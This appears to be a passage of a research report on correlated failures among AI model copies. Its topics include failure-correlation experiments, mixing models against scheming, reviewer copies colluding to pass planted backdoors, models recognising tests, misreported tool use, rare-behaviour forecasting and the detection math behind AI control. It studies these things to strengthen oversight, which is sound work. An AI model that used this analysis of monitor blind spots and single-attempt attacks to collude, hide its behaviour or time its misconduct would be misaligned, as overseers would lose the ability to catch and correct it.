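Bhardwaj and colleagues (August 2026) made the largest direct measurement of copies working together. They ran 18,000 missions in which one agent did part of a retail or financial task and handed its work to another. The tasks included adding up orders, applying a refund policy and checking names against a watchlist. Ordinary code scored each agent separately, which avoided the errors an AI judge could introduce.

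The first agent was always Mistral Small, a fairly small model with 24 billion parameters. The second agent was another copy of Mistral Small in 6,000 missions, a different model from the same vendor in another 6,000, and a model from Google in the last 6,000. The odds ratio in the table is the odds of the second agent failing when the first has failed, divided by those odds when the first has succeeded. It would be 1 if the failures were independent.

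| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both fail, if independent | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | nearly 800 |
| Different model, same vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | about 130 |
| Different model, different vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | about 110 |

With two copies of one model, at least one agent failed in 2,418 missions, and both failed in 2,177 of them, or 90%. When the first agent failed, the second did its own part correctly only 8% of the time. The pairwise correlation was 0.92.

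Switching to a different model clearly weakened the association. Switching vendors as well made no reliable further difference, contrary to the researchers' preregistered prediction. They tested only one model of each kind, so this is weak evidence about vendors in general. The same-vendor model was also less capable, so it failed more often overall. The odds ratio is less sensitive than simple overlap to such differences in ability, but the researchers chose to emphasize it only after seeing the data.

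The practical gain from switching models was small, even though the odds ratio fell by a factor of seven. Joint failures fell from 36.3% to 33.1% of missions, and the second agent succeeded in 13% of the missions where the first failed, up from 8%.

Part of the association could come from the handoff, since an agent that receives bad work is more likely to produce bad work. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore ran smaller tests in which agents worked in parallel without seeing one another's output. Copies of one model still failed together far more often than independence predicts. With two agents, using a model from a different vendor cut the odds ratio from roughly 150 to 18. The association was weaker without a handoff but still strong.

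In another parallel test, two of the three agents always ran Mistral Small, and the researchers changed only the third agent's model. The association between the two unchanged agents stayed the same, so drift in the tasks or the computers is unlikely to have caused the differences between models.

The tests do not separate the effect of the copies' shared weights from the effect of the missions' difficulty. If 37% of the missions were too hard for any small model and the rest were easy, any two small models would fail on almost exactly the same missions. Shared weights could explain only how much more strongly failures are associated between copies of one model than between different models, and that gap reflects differences in ability as well as in outlook.

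A further test, with Grok 4.5 as the first agent, suggests that improving the first agent can matter more than diversifying. Grok failed only 1.7% of its 1,901 scored missions. The second agent, still Mistral Small, failed 5.9%, compared with about 37% when it received work from another Mistral Small. But it failed all 33 missions that Grok failed, when about two would be expected if their failures were independent. The better first agent made joint failure much rarer, but the remaining failures were no more independent.

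All of these failures were ordinary mistakes on routine tasks, so they do not show how often two copies would both choose to do something harmful, or whether one would report the other. Larger models may also behave differently, and the experiment took only about four hours on one day. The experiment is still strong evidence against multiplying failure probabilities when one copy checks another, because the product underestimated how often both copies failed by a factor of 2.5, even for failures this common.

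### Mixing models so that they don't all turn bad

The case for variety is somewhat different when the danger is a hidden bad disposition. Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI security, has argued that probably fewer than 1% of Google's staff are spies, whereas the copies of one AI model are probably either all working against the company or all innocent. Requiring two people to approve a risky action is a good defense against spies when they are rare. If 1% of staff are spies, a random pair consists of two spies 1 time in 10,000, but if a model has a 1% chance of being treacherous, two of its copies are both treacherous 1 time in 100.

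In a post on the forum LessWrong, Cleo starts from Shlegeris's point and asks which of several models an operator should run when it fully trusts none of them. Running only the most trusted model gives the best chance that no copy is scheming (secretly working against the operator), while running a mixture gives the best chance that at least some copies are honest. The right choice depends on the shape of the harm curve.

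Cleo's example has ten models and three possible worlds. All the models scheme in the first world, none do in the second, and in the third each model schemes independently, with a 10% chance for the most trusted model and 20% for each of the other nine. The chance of catastrophe is s^η, where s is the share of running copies that scheme. When η (eta) is high, catastrophe is likely only if nearly all the copies scheme, and when it is low, a few are enough. The table compares the two choices in the third world, with equal numbers of copies of each model in the mixture.

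| Shape of the harm curve | Only the most trusted model | Equal mixture of ten |
|---|---|---|
| One scheming model is enough | 10% | 88% |
| η = 0.5 | 10% | 40% |
| η = 1 | 10% | 19% |
| η = 2 | 10% | 5.1% |
| η = 5 | 10% | 0.24% |

The trusted model's figure never changes, because either all its copies scheme or none do. The mixture is dangerous when a small minority can do the damage, but very safe when an honest minority can prevent it. Cleo thinks the second situation is more likely, mainly because honest models could expose the signals schemers send each other, the flaws they hide in software and the abilities they conceal. Cleo's strongest exceptions are leaking secrets, sabotaging research and blackmail, where a few scheming copies might be enough.

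An operator can also face both kinds of risk at once. It might run only the trusted model on machines that hold secrets, since a single leak there is enough to cause harm, and use other models to check important code, since one honest reviewer may catch the problem.

Mixing doesn't reduce the risk in the world where every model schemes. Suppose that world has a 5% chance, the third world has a 50% chance, and η is 5 (the first two numbers are invented). The total risk is 10% with the trusted model alone and 5.1% with the mixture. Mixing nearly eliminates the risk from the third world, but the 5% from the world where every model schemes remains, just as βq remains however many pumps are added. Developers train their models on similar data with similar methods, so this shared risk may be large.

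A commenter on the post doubted that a mixture would be so much safer in practice. In the commenter's example, a model has a 50% chance of being misaligned and, if it is, its copies have a 30% chance of stealing their own weights despite monitoring. Running only that model therefore carries a 15% risk. A mixture that certainly contains some misaligned copies is better only if it cuts their chance of success from 30% to below 15%. The commenter expected little benefit from giving the bad copies fewer opportunities, was unsure whether the other benefits would be enough, and called for experiments. Another reader asked what would happen if schemers from different models had similar aims and cooperated.

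The commenter's comparison is a fairer test than the ten-model example because it leaves open how much the honest copies accomplish, while the example assumes that amount through η. Nobody has measured that amount for advanced models. The commenter still favored mixtures, partly because operators have better options than one model or an even split.

### Where the engineering analogy ends

Engineers estimate β from records of past failures or from checklists of design features, but no such records exist for rare, deliberate acts by AI systems. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a company's own audit team, using a second agent of the same model family and ordinary logs, would find only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. That result depends on the assumptions that 90% of failures are common and that the team has a 60% chance of reporting what it finds, so it is a useful warning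 about how weak such an audit could be rather than a measurement.

A β measured on ordinary mistakes is a poor guide to how often a reviewer will miss deliberate flaws, which matter most. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of its fellow copy's honest mistakes but misses every deliberate backdoor, and one flaw in 1,000 is deliberate. Testing it on 1,000 typical flaws would show a miss rate of about 20%, almost exactly the rate for honest mistakes, so the test wouldn't reveal that the reviewer misses every backdoor.

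Unlike a backup pump, a copy can also respond to its situation. A copy reviewing code can read that it is the final check, and may recognize its own model's style. If it has the same bad disposition as the copy that wrote the code, it can let a planted flaw pass without the two communicating or agreeing beforehand. So β changes with context, and a value from one set of tasks may not hold for another.

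Operators can make this kind of cooperation harder. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite experiments in which paraphrasing work before review, sampling it again or using a weaker but more trusted model restored some of the protection that collusion had removed. Ghanem proposes measuring the problem by comparing how often a reviewer misses its partner's flaws with how often it misses flaws from elsewhere. If it misses 30% of its partner's flaws and 10% of the others, its partner's flaws are three times as likely to escape as they would be if the two models failed independently. This method requires a set of known flaws, so it works better for ordinary mistakes than for deliberate ones.

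A check that uses no language model doesn't share the copies' dispositions. A simple program that blocks any payment above $10,000 works the same way whether the copies make mistakes or conspire, but it can't stop a thousand harmful payments of $9,000. A person can catch some of those, although Ghanem warns that someone who reads the AI's verdict before forming an opinion is no longer an independent check.

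## What a clean test record of one model shows

A developer usually has to rely on tests to decide whether to release a model. Shared weights help because testing one copy also tests the dispositions of all the others. But a flaw that the tests miss is also in every copy, so the developer needs to know how much a record without failures can rule out.

### The rule of three

Suppose a tester runs a model n times and sees no failures. If the runs are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n. By convention, the tester rejects any value of p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives satisfies

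(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability p after n clean runs is about 3/n. After 30,000 clean runs, that is 1 in 10,000. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

A record of 30,000 clean runs can't exclude a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, which would mean about 100 failures in a million runs. The 95% describes the method, in that if p were above the bound, a clean record would turn up less than 5% of the time. To get a probability that this particular model is safe, the tester also needs a prior judgment.

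### Thirty thousand runs of three hundred prompts

Testers often run the same prompt many times. Suppose the 30,000 runs are 300 prompts with 100 runs each. Runs of one prompt have most of their context in common, so their outcomes tend to agree. If there are m runs per prompt and two runs of the same prompt have correlation ρ, the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent runs that would carry as much information, is

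n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The denominator has the same form as the factor by which correlation increases the variance of the number of failures. With ρ = 0.9, the denominator is 90.1, so the 30,000 runs give about as much information as 333 independent runs. The bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 3/333, or about 0.9%.

Suppose each prompt is either safe or bad, and the model fails on a bad prompt 90% of the time, which gives a correlation of about 0.9 between runs on the same prompt. A hundred clean runs practically prove that a prompt is safe, but three or four would have done nearly as well. The tester has effectively made 300 observations, one per prompt, so by the rule of three, up to 1% of all prompts could be bad. With a 90% failure rate on those prompts, the upper bound on the overall failure rate is 0.9%.

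A clean record gives no information about ρ, because 30,000 successes look the same whatever the correlation is. If ρ were 0.01, the effective sample size would be about 15,000 and the bound would be 1 in 5,000. The tester has to estimate ρ from tests in which some model failed, or assume the worst case, where ρ is 1, and count each prompt once.

### More samples, more contexts, more models

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out how much repetition helps when a tester wants a model's average score. With n questions and K answers to each,

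variance of the average = (variance between questions + noise within questions / K) / n

Sampling more answers to each question reduces only the variance that comes from randomness in the model's answers, while adding questions also reduces the variance that comes from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. A second answer to each question cuts the variance of the average score by a third, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

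Extra samples can also reveal rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always took the most likely next word (a temperature of zero), it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. One clean answer is therefore weak evidence that a prompt is safe, and testing only at a temperature of zero would miss most of these failures.

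Running the same prompt more times reveals little about other prompts, even similar ones. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. They estimated that Phi-4, one of the five models, would respond harmfully about once in a million tries to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but 19% of the time to one rewording of it. A tester who ran the original wording 100,000 times would probably have recorded no failures.

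Testing separately trained models reduces a different uncertainty, about how often a training method produces a bad disposition. One model is only one result of the method, however long it is tested. Even if the tests could detect every bad disposition, one clean model would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a method that produces bad models 95% of the time. Sixty clean models would lower that bound to about 5%. A developer that plans to release only the model it tested may not need to know this rate, which matters more to one that retrains the model and wants to rely on the old results. Nobody is likely to train sixty frontier models for such a test, and models that share training data would not be independent trials.

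### Error bars in current practice

Researchers who report test scores increasingly have tools for handling clustered data. A standard error measures how far an average is likely to be from the true value. Miller recommends a clustered version for questions that come in related groups:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. Here s_i and s_j are the two questions' scores, and s̄ is the overall average. The added term is about zero when scores within a group are unrelated, and each group counts as one observation when its scores are identical.

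The correction can be large. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. In results from Anthropic models, Miller found that the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The square of this ratio is about 9, so the questions carried only as much information as roughly 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, the ratio was only 1.10.

Hierarchical models go further by estimating the variation at each level, such as repeated answers, questions and subjects. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system from the UK AI Security Institute. It uses partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate toward those of related groups, most strongly where the group has little data. If a model solved three of four tasks in one category but 30% of tasks elsewhere, its estimated success rate in that category would fall between 30% and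 75%. This is useful for expensive tests of agents, which may yield fewer than 20 results.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that hierarchical statistical models remain largely absent from AI evaluation, and that methods that ignore hierarchical structure can produce spurious differences between AI models. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software package, argues that the statistical methods already existed but evaluators lacked a ready-made tool for them.

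These methods are mainly used to estimate average ability and compare models, and they are less helpful when a record contains no failures. Every score then equals the average, so both the ordinary and the clustered standard error are zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. A hierarchical model avoids this problem, but its answer depends heavily on the analyst's starting assumptions.

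The clustered formula also treats the groups of questions as independent of one another, which is reasonable for passages from different books. But every question goes to the same weights. If the tester is uncertain about a disposition in those weights, the whole test is a single cluster. Luettgau and colleagues' framework could include a level for separately trained models, but data from one model can't show how much those models differ.

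### From a clean record to a probability

Bayes' rule handles uncertainty about the weights directly. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a certain dangerous disposition, which would show in each test run with probability s. If a model without the disposition never fails in this way, then after n independent clean runs

P(disposition) = 0.01 × (1 − s)^n / (0.01 × (1 − s)^n + 0.99)

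If s is 1 in 1,000, a model with the disposition would get through 3,000 runs about 5% of the time. A clean record then lowers the tester's probability that the model has the disposition from 1% to about 0.05%. If s is zero, because the disposition never shows under test conditions, models with and without it always pass, and the probability stays at 1%.

The table adds two cases in between. In one, the disposition always shows on 1 prompt in 1,000 and never on the others, and the tester runs each prompt 100 times. In the other, the tester thinks the disposition, if present, is equally likely to show in 1 run in 1,000 or to never show. All the numbers are illustrative.

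| How the disposition would behave in tests | After 3,000 clean runs | After 30,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| Shows in 1 run in 1,000 | 0.05% | practically zero |
| Always shows on 1 prompt in 1,000 (100 runs per prompt) | 0.97% | 0.74% |
| Even odds: 1 run in 1,000, or never | 0.53% | 0.50% |
| Never shows | 1% | 1% |

In the even-odds case, the first 3,000 runs remove nearly all the risk that these tests can remove. The remaining half a percent is almost entirely the chance that the model has a disposition the tests can't detect, so the tester should stop adding runs and change the tests.

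Because copies share their dispositions, a remaining probability of 0.05% is a 1-in-2,000 chance that every copy has this one.

### When the tests themselves may be correlated

Engineers have the same problem with safety software. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a target from the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its hardwired backup protection system was allowed to fail on at most 1 in 10,000 of the occasions when it needed to act. The software-based main system had an easier target of 1 in 1,000. By the 99% version of the rule of three, an assessor would need about 46,000 clean tests to support the stricter target.

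Salako and Zhao drop the assumption that the tests are independent. They describe a series of tests with two numbers: x, the chance that any one test fails, and λ (lambda), the chance that a failure is followed by another. The probability of n clean tests is then

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))^(n − 1)

If λ equals x, a failure doesn't make the next one more likely, and the formula reduces to (1 − x)^n. If λ is 1, the first result repeats forever, and the chance of a clean record is 1 − x however long the series is. A system that just missed the target would pass 46,000 tests 1% of the time if the tests were independent and 99.99% of the time if they were perfectly correlated.

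An assessor rarely knows λ. Salako and Zhao therefore ask for a prior distribution for x and a probability, such as 5%, that the tests are positively correlated. Their method finds the lowest confidence that the system meets the target that is compatible with those judgments. In this worst case, the probability of correlation is assigned to systems that miss the target but would still produce a clean record.

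The assessor started out 60%, 63% or 83% confident that the system met the target, depending on which of three priors applied. If the assessor assumed independence, confidence rose toward certainty as clean tests accumulated. With a 5% doubt about independence, confidence rose more slowly, peaked and then fell toward zero. Doubt about negative correlation, where a failure makes the next one less likely, had no visible effect.

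A cruder example with invented numbers shows why confidence can fall. Suppose the assessor gives a 60% chance that the system is good and fails 1 time in 100,000, and a 40% chance that it is bad and fails 1 time in 1,000. In the last column, 5 percentage points of that 40% are for the case where the system is bad and the tests are perfectly correlated.

| Clean tests | Confidence that the system is good, assuming independence | With a 5% doubt |
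|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 3,000 | 97% | 90% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 92% |
| 100,000 | practically 100% | 82% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 0.05% |

Even the good system should fail about ten times in a million independent tests, and the chance that it never fails is about 1 in 22,000. If a million tests produce no failures, a better explanation is that something is wrong with the testing. Salako and Zhao suggest that the tests might be too easy to be representative, or that whatever checks the results might be missing failures.

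The fall toward zero depends on the assumption that even a good system sometimes fails. Salako and Zhao note that in preliminary results, the cautious answer is much closer to the ordinary one if the software might have no faults. In the earlier example, where the tester began with a 1% suspicion, a safe model never failed, so clean runs could not make the tester more suspicious. A language model is unlikely to be free of every fault, but it could well be free of one particular disposition, so which result applies depends on what the tester counts as a failure.

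*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that assuming tests are independent sometimes makes little or no difference to the result and sometimes makes a difference far too large to ignore. It also finds that a record with no failures can justify less confidence in the software than a record with some. For AI models, one practical response is to run the same tests on a model deliberately trained to misbehave. If that model also passes, the tests are probably flawed.

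### Tests that look like real use

A model might never show a disposition in tests because it can tell it is being tested. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had GPT-5.2 read transcripts and judge whether each came from a test or ordinary use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each type of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. This shows that the model can tell the difference when asked, but not that it behaves differently. Its reasoning also explicitly mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in alignment tests, compared with 0.018% in real use.

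Williams and colleagues at OpenAI propose more realistic tests, in which they cut off real conversations with an earlier model after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. On three measures of how far a model recognizes or reasons about testing, the results were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations. A model that behaves differently when it notices a test would therefore have much less evidence that it was being tested.

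Across 60 comparisons, predicted and actual rates of misbehavior had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real software environments.

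Even realistic tests can miss rare failures. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers looked for new kinds of misbehavior in about 700,000 real conversations and found none. They had assumed that an audit would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten such kinds. For the chance of missing any of them to stay at 5%, each kind had to be common enough to appear about 20 times on average, or in 0.00286% of conversations. The rule of three would have given a limit nearly seven times lower, because it assumes that the tester notices even a single failure.

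Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it even once is about 10%, yet it would happen about 100 times in a billion conversations.

They also found that rates of misbehavior often varied more during one model's time in use than from one model to the next. Updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this. An average over several months can conceal a week when the rate was much higher, which matters when assessing the risk of mass failure.

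### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Jones and colleagues' *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* describes a way to learn more than a test shows directly. It starts from the chance that a given request produces the behavior, called the request's elicitation probability. Even if no test run fails, a model that would fail 1 time in 10,000 on its worst test request is a greater risk than one that would fail 1 time in a billion. The researchers can calculate the elicitation probability of a fixed harmful sentence from the model's word probabilities, but for a more general behavior they have to sample many answers.

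They then convert each probability p into a score, ψ (psi):

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and the like, says that the highest values from many kinds of data follow one of three patterns. Under the one that Jones and colleagues use, the Gumbel pattern, the highest scores satisfy

log(share of requests scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit this straight line to the ten highest test scores and extend it. To forecast the worst of 100,000 requests, they read off the score that 1 in 100,000 requests should exceed.

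In an invented example, a test of 1,000 requests produces no failures, but the top 1% of requests have elicitation probabilities above 1 in a million, and the top 0.1% above 1 in 10,000. Written as a power of ten, the threshold's exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If the straight-line trend holds, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in rarity. The forecast elicitation probability is then about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 requests and about 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

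The researchers tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, forecasts for the worst request were that close 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The method also forecast fairly well how often different instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers, but only on artificial multiple-choice questions.

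All of this assumes that the test requests and the later ones come from the same distribution. The test must also include the kinds of request that cause the most trouble, which random sampling doesn't guarantee. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines what happens when those kinds are missing. If a dangerous kind of request is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear among the later requests, the line describes only the harmless kinds, and the forecast can be far too low.

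They found errors in the same direction with real user messages. They took messages that a public dataset marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, by a factor of about 60 in one example chosen for its large error. They also proved that two sets of requests can look almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the model receives enough requests.

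Their remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures fall on the line. In a game where a model had to protect a password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. The method has so far worked on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and only for the kinds of failure included in the training.

Angell and colleagues (2026) improve the measurements that such forecasts need. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and reweight the results to recover the original probabilities. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also accurately forecast the worst case among unseen requests, but they split the rewordings of each question at random, so nearly every question appeared in some form in both the requests used for the forecast and the unseen ones. Forecasting the worst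 case for entirely new questions would be harder.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion by splitting a rare event into a chain of more likely steps. They studied single words in very small models. Some older methods often returned an estimate of exactly zero for such events, which a reader could mistake for safety. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply a similar idea to whole answers without access to a model's internals. Their estimates changed substantially depending on how they generated the prompts, and they warn against treating the estimates as rates in real use.

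Jones and colleagues' method can capture one important kind of correlated failure. If a disposition makes some requests much more dangerous than others, and weaker signs of it appear in the test, the method can forecast how bad the worst requests will be for every copy that receives them. It can't capture a disposition that shows only in response to a trigger that no test request contained, or failures that spread from copy to copy.

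The forecast also does not cover a dangerous request that reaches many copies at once, because it treats the requests as separate draws. In the invented example, the worst of 100,000 requests causes failure 1 time in 60. If 10,000 copies receive that request in a day, about 170 of them will fail. The forecast would have correctly predicted the 1 in 60 rate but put the chance of 170 failures at practically zero.

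## What one detected failure reveals about the other copies

Testers may miss a bad disposition before release but discover it when a copy acts on it. A harmful act by one copy of an AI model is evidence about all the copies, whereas a worn bearing in one pump is little evidence about the bearings in other pumps. A correction to the model also reaches every copy that runs the new version. Both advantages depend on somebody noticing the first failures in time.

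### From one failure to the rest

In the invented case of the rare disposition, the model had a 1-in-1,000 chance of having a disposition that made each copy fail 1% of the time. Suppose each copy can also fail through an isolated mishap, with a chance of 1 in 100,000. An auditor picks one session at random and finds a failure. Beforehand, a failure caused by the disposition was as likely as one caused by a mishap (0.001 × 0.01 is also 1 in 100,000), so the probability that the model has the disposition rises from 0.1% to about 50%. If the auditor then checks 300 more sessions and finds no other failure, that probability drops to about 5%.

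How much a failure reveals about the other copies depends on how it was detected. If staff watch all 10,000 copies, isolated mishaps alone will cause at least one failure in 9.5% of periods, so learning only that some copy has failed raises the probability of the disposition to just 1%. Counting the failures settles whether the disposition is present, because the disposition would cause about 100 failures, while isolated mishaps would usually cause only one.

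In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that after finding an incident it would expect to reverse the damage, look for similar actions and reverse those, patch its safeguards, and change how it trains later models. Anthropic had not evaluated how well such investigations work against a misaligned model. It expected them to catch blatant misalignment but not always subtler forms.

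A correction applied to every copy can still be incomplete. After Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises, Anthropic built a simulated exercise with a similar misconfiguration. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning behind Mythos 5's behavior, which makes it harder to know what a correction has failed to fix.

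### How fast copies act and how fast people respond

Suppose harmful acts happen one after another, staff have a 20% chance of noticing each, and they stop every copy as soon as they notice one. The chance that the first k acts go unnoticed is 0.8^k. On average, 1/0.2 = 5 acts occur, including the one staff notice, and about 11% of the time more than ten occur. Stopping the other copies would achieve little if they didn't share the disposition to act harmfully.

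That limit disappears if all the copies act before anyone can respond. If 10,000 copies act within the same minute, staff are practically certain to detect the failure and will notice about 2,000 of the acts, but by then all 10,000 will have happened.

Most cases lie in between. If harmful acts occur at random times at an average rate r, staff notice each with probability d, and stopping the copies takes a further time T, the expected number of acts is

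1/d + r × T

The table uses d = 0.2 and invented values for the rest.

| Pace of harmful acts | Stopping takes an hour | Stopping takes a day | Stopping takes 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a week | 5 | 5 | 18 |
| One an hour | 6 | 29 | about 2,200 |
| 1,000 an hour | about 1,000 | about 24,000 | about 2.2 million |

The quality of the monitoring matters most when acts are rare, because few of them happen during a slow response. When acts are frequent, nearly all the damage comes from the delay. At 1,000 acts an hour, halving a one-day delay prevents 12,000 acts, while doubling d from 0.2 to 0.4 prevents only 2.5 on average.

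The formula also assumes that staff have an independent 20% chance of catching each act. The average could be 20% because monitoring always catches one kind of harmful act and never catches four others. If a disposition leads copies to repeat one of those four kinds, monitoring will miss it every time. Anthropic later checked whether its newer safeguards would have caught three of its incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behavior reliably, but new monitors that review records afterwards caught two of the three and missed the one involving Mythos 5. If another copy did the same thing, those review monitors might well miss it again.

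### Would a model try only once?

In its April report, Anthropic argued that serious misbehavior by Mythos Preview inside the company would probably come to light because there would be repeated chances to catch it. Its main monitoring was asynchronous, meaning it reviewed records after the copies had acted. Anthropic's best guess was that this would catch most kinds of misbehavior in any one record. It also expected that a model that attempted serious harm would probably do so more than once.

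The argument for repetition treats the decisions on separate opportunities as roughly independent. Let n be the number of good opportunities and a the chance that the model attempts harm on each. The probability of exactly one attempt is

n × a × (1 − a)^(n − 1)

The probability of exactly one attempt is highest when a = 1/n, which makes the expected number of attempts 1. Even then, it is only about 37% (1/e) for large n. A footnote in the report gives a probability of about 63% that the model would attempt harm "never or at least twice". The printed formula is missing a "1 −", but the 63% is correct.

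However, the 63% includes the case where the model never tries. At this rate, which Anthropic chose as the hardest case, the chances are about 37% for no attempts, 37% for one and 26% for two or more. If the model attempts harm at least once, the probability that it does so only once is 0.37/0.63, or about 58%.

The general result depends on m, the expected number of attempts. If there are many opportunities, each with a small chance of an attempt, then

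P(exactly one, given at least one) = m / (e^m − 1)

This falls below one half when m exceeds about 1.26. The table also shows the probability that monitoring detects at least one attempt, given that at least one occurs, if it detects each attempt independently with probability 20% or 90%.

| Expected attempts, m | Exactly one attempt | Noticed, at 20% each | Noticed, at 90% each |
|---|---|---|---|
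| 0.1 | 95% | 21% | 90% |
| 1 | 58% | 29% | 94% |
| 1.26 | 50% | 31% | 95% |
| 3 | 16% | 47% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 86% | over 99.9% |

If monitoring is as good as Anthropic believed, it will probably detect even a single attempt, and the claim about repetition is hardly needed. If monitoring is weak, two attempts are not enough to make detection likely. With a 20% chance of detecting each attempt, it takes at least four attempts before detection becomes more likely than not.

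Anthropic added that a model is unlikely to tune its rate perfectly, which makes "never or at least twice" even more likely. But a rate that is too low mostly makes "never" more likely, and any attempt that does occur is then almost certainly the only one. Uncertainty about the rate can still support the argument, because a first attempt is more likely to come from a model with a high rate. If the expected number of attempts, m, is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10, only 8% of the cases with any attempt have exactly one. If there is a 99% chance that m is 0.1 and a 1% chance that it is 10, the figure is 86%. The conclusion therefore depends on how plausible a high rate was before any attempt was detected.

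### When a shared disposition produces repeated attempts

In a widely used model, a disposition that shows in ordinary work easily passes the threshold of 1.26 expected cases. At a rate of one attempt per 1,000 opportunities, 1,260 opportunities are enough. Much rarer behavior can also recur. In the April report, Anthropic's automated review found the model being dishonest about working around obstacles, or trying to make this harder to notice, in less than 0.0002% of responses. At exactly 0.0002%, 630,000 responses would produce 1.26 expected cases.

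A model that causes harm only in response to a rare trigger may make just one attempt. If the trigger is expected to occur 0.1 times on average while the model is in service, and a copy always acts on it, nearly every case of harm will involve a single attempt. The same applies to a model that acts only on an exceptional opportunity.

The argument needs attempts to be spread out in time as well as numerous, so it can fail for a trigger that reaches many copies at once, even one that easily passes the threshold. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that an event will lead 10,000 copies to attempt harm within a minute. The expected number of attempts is 10, but if the event happens, there is no time to learn from the first attempt before the rest occur. The copies' decisions are also far from independent, since they all depend on the same event.

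Anthropic's supporting evidence includes the test described earlier, in which models that tried to act at a low rate in realistic settings never acted at all. This makes it less likely that a model could deliberately ration its attempts. But making no attempts falls under the "never" part of the 63%, and the result is not evidence that a model that tries once will try again. It also has little bearing on rare triggers, which can cause a single attempt without any rationing.

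Anthropic thought that if a complex plan or a harmful influence spread from one copy to another and reached hundreds of them over a few days, an employee would probably come across it. By Anthropic's own account, this limits the risk from attacks that take days and from damage that people can repair. It would help much less if the spread took hours.

Anthropic also listed exceptions. It did not expect its monitoring to catch a model that deliberately held back effort, or threats that involve no harmful code. It expected less protection if someone had planted the misalignment through the training data. The repetition argument does not apply to an attack that makes further attempts less likely by changing the model or its instructions. Reviewing records afterwards is unsuitable for actions that can't be undone.

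### The argument in August

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) develops the argument as Claim 5.1, which is that Anthropic will probably prevent catastrophic harm from reversible threats in its internal use of AI, if the misalignment is already known or appears only in certain contexts. The report makes separate claims about the misalignment risks from models deliberately holding back effort, from irreversible threats and from use by outside customers.

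Claim 5.1 depends on four steps. A model that takes harmful actions will probably try several times, many of the attempts will probably happen where Anthropic monitors, and Anthropic will probably detect at least one and then probably prevent the catastrophe. Multiplying the four probabilities is valid if each is conditional on the steps before it. If each were 90%, for example, all four would hold about 66% of the time.

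Mowshowitz doubts that a serious attempt would stand out from the misbehavior that monitors already detect and people tolerate. If he is right, a monitor could flag several attempts without anyone treating them as a reason to stop the model. More attempts do not necessarily make this last step, acting on a flag, more reliable.

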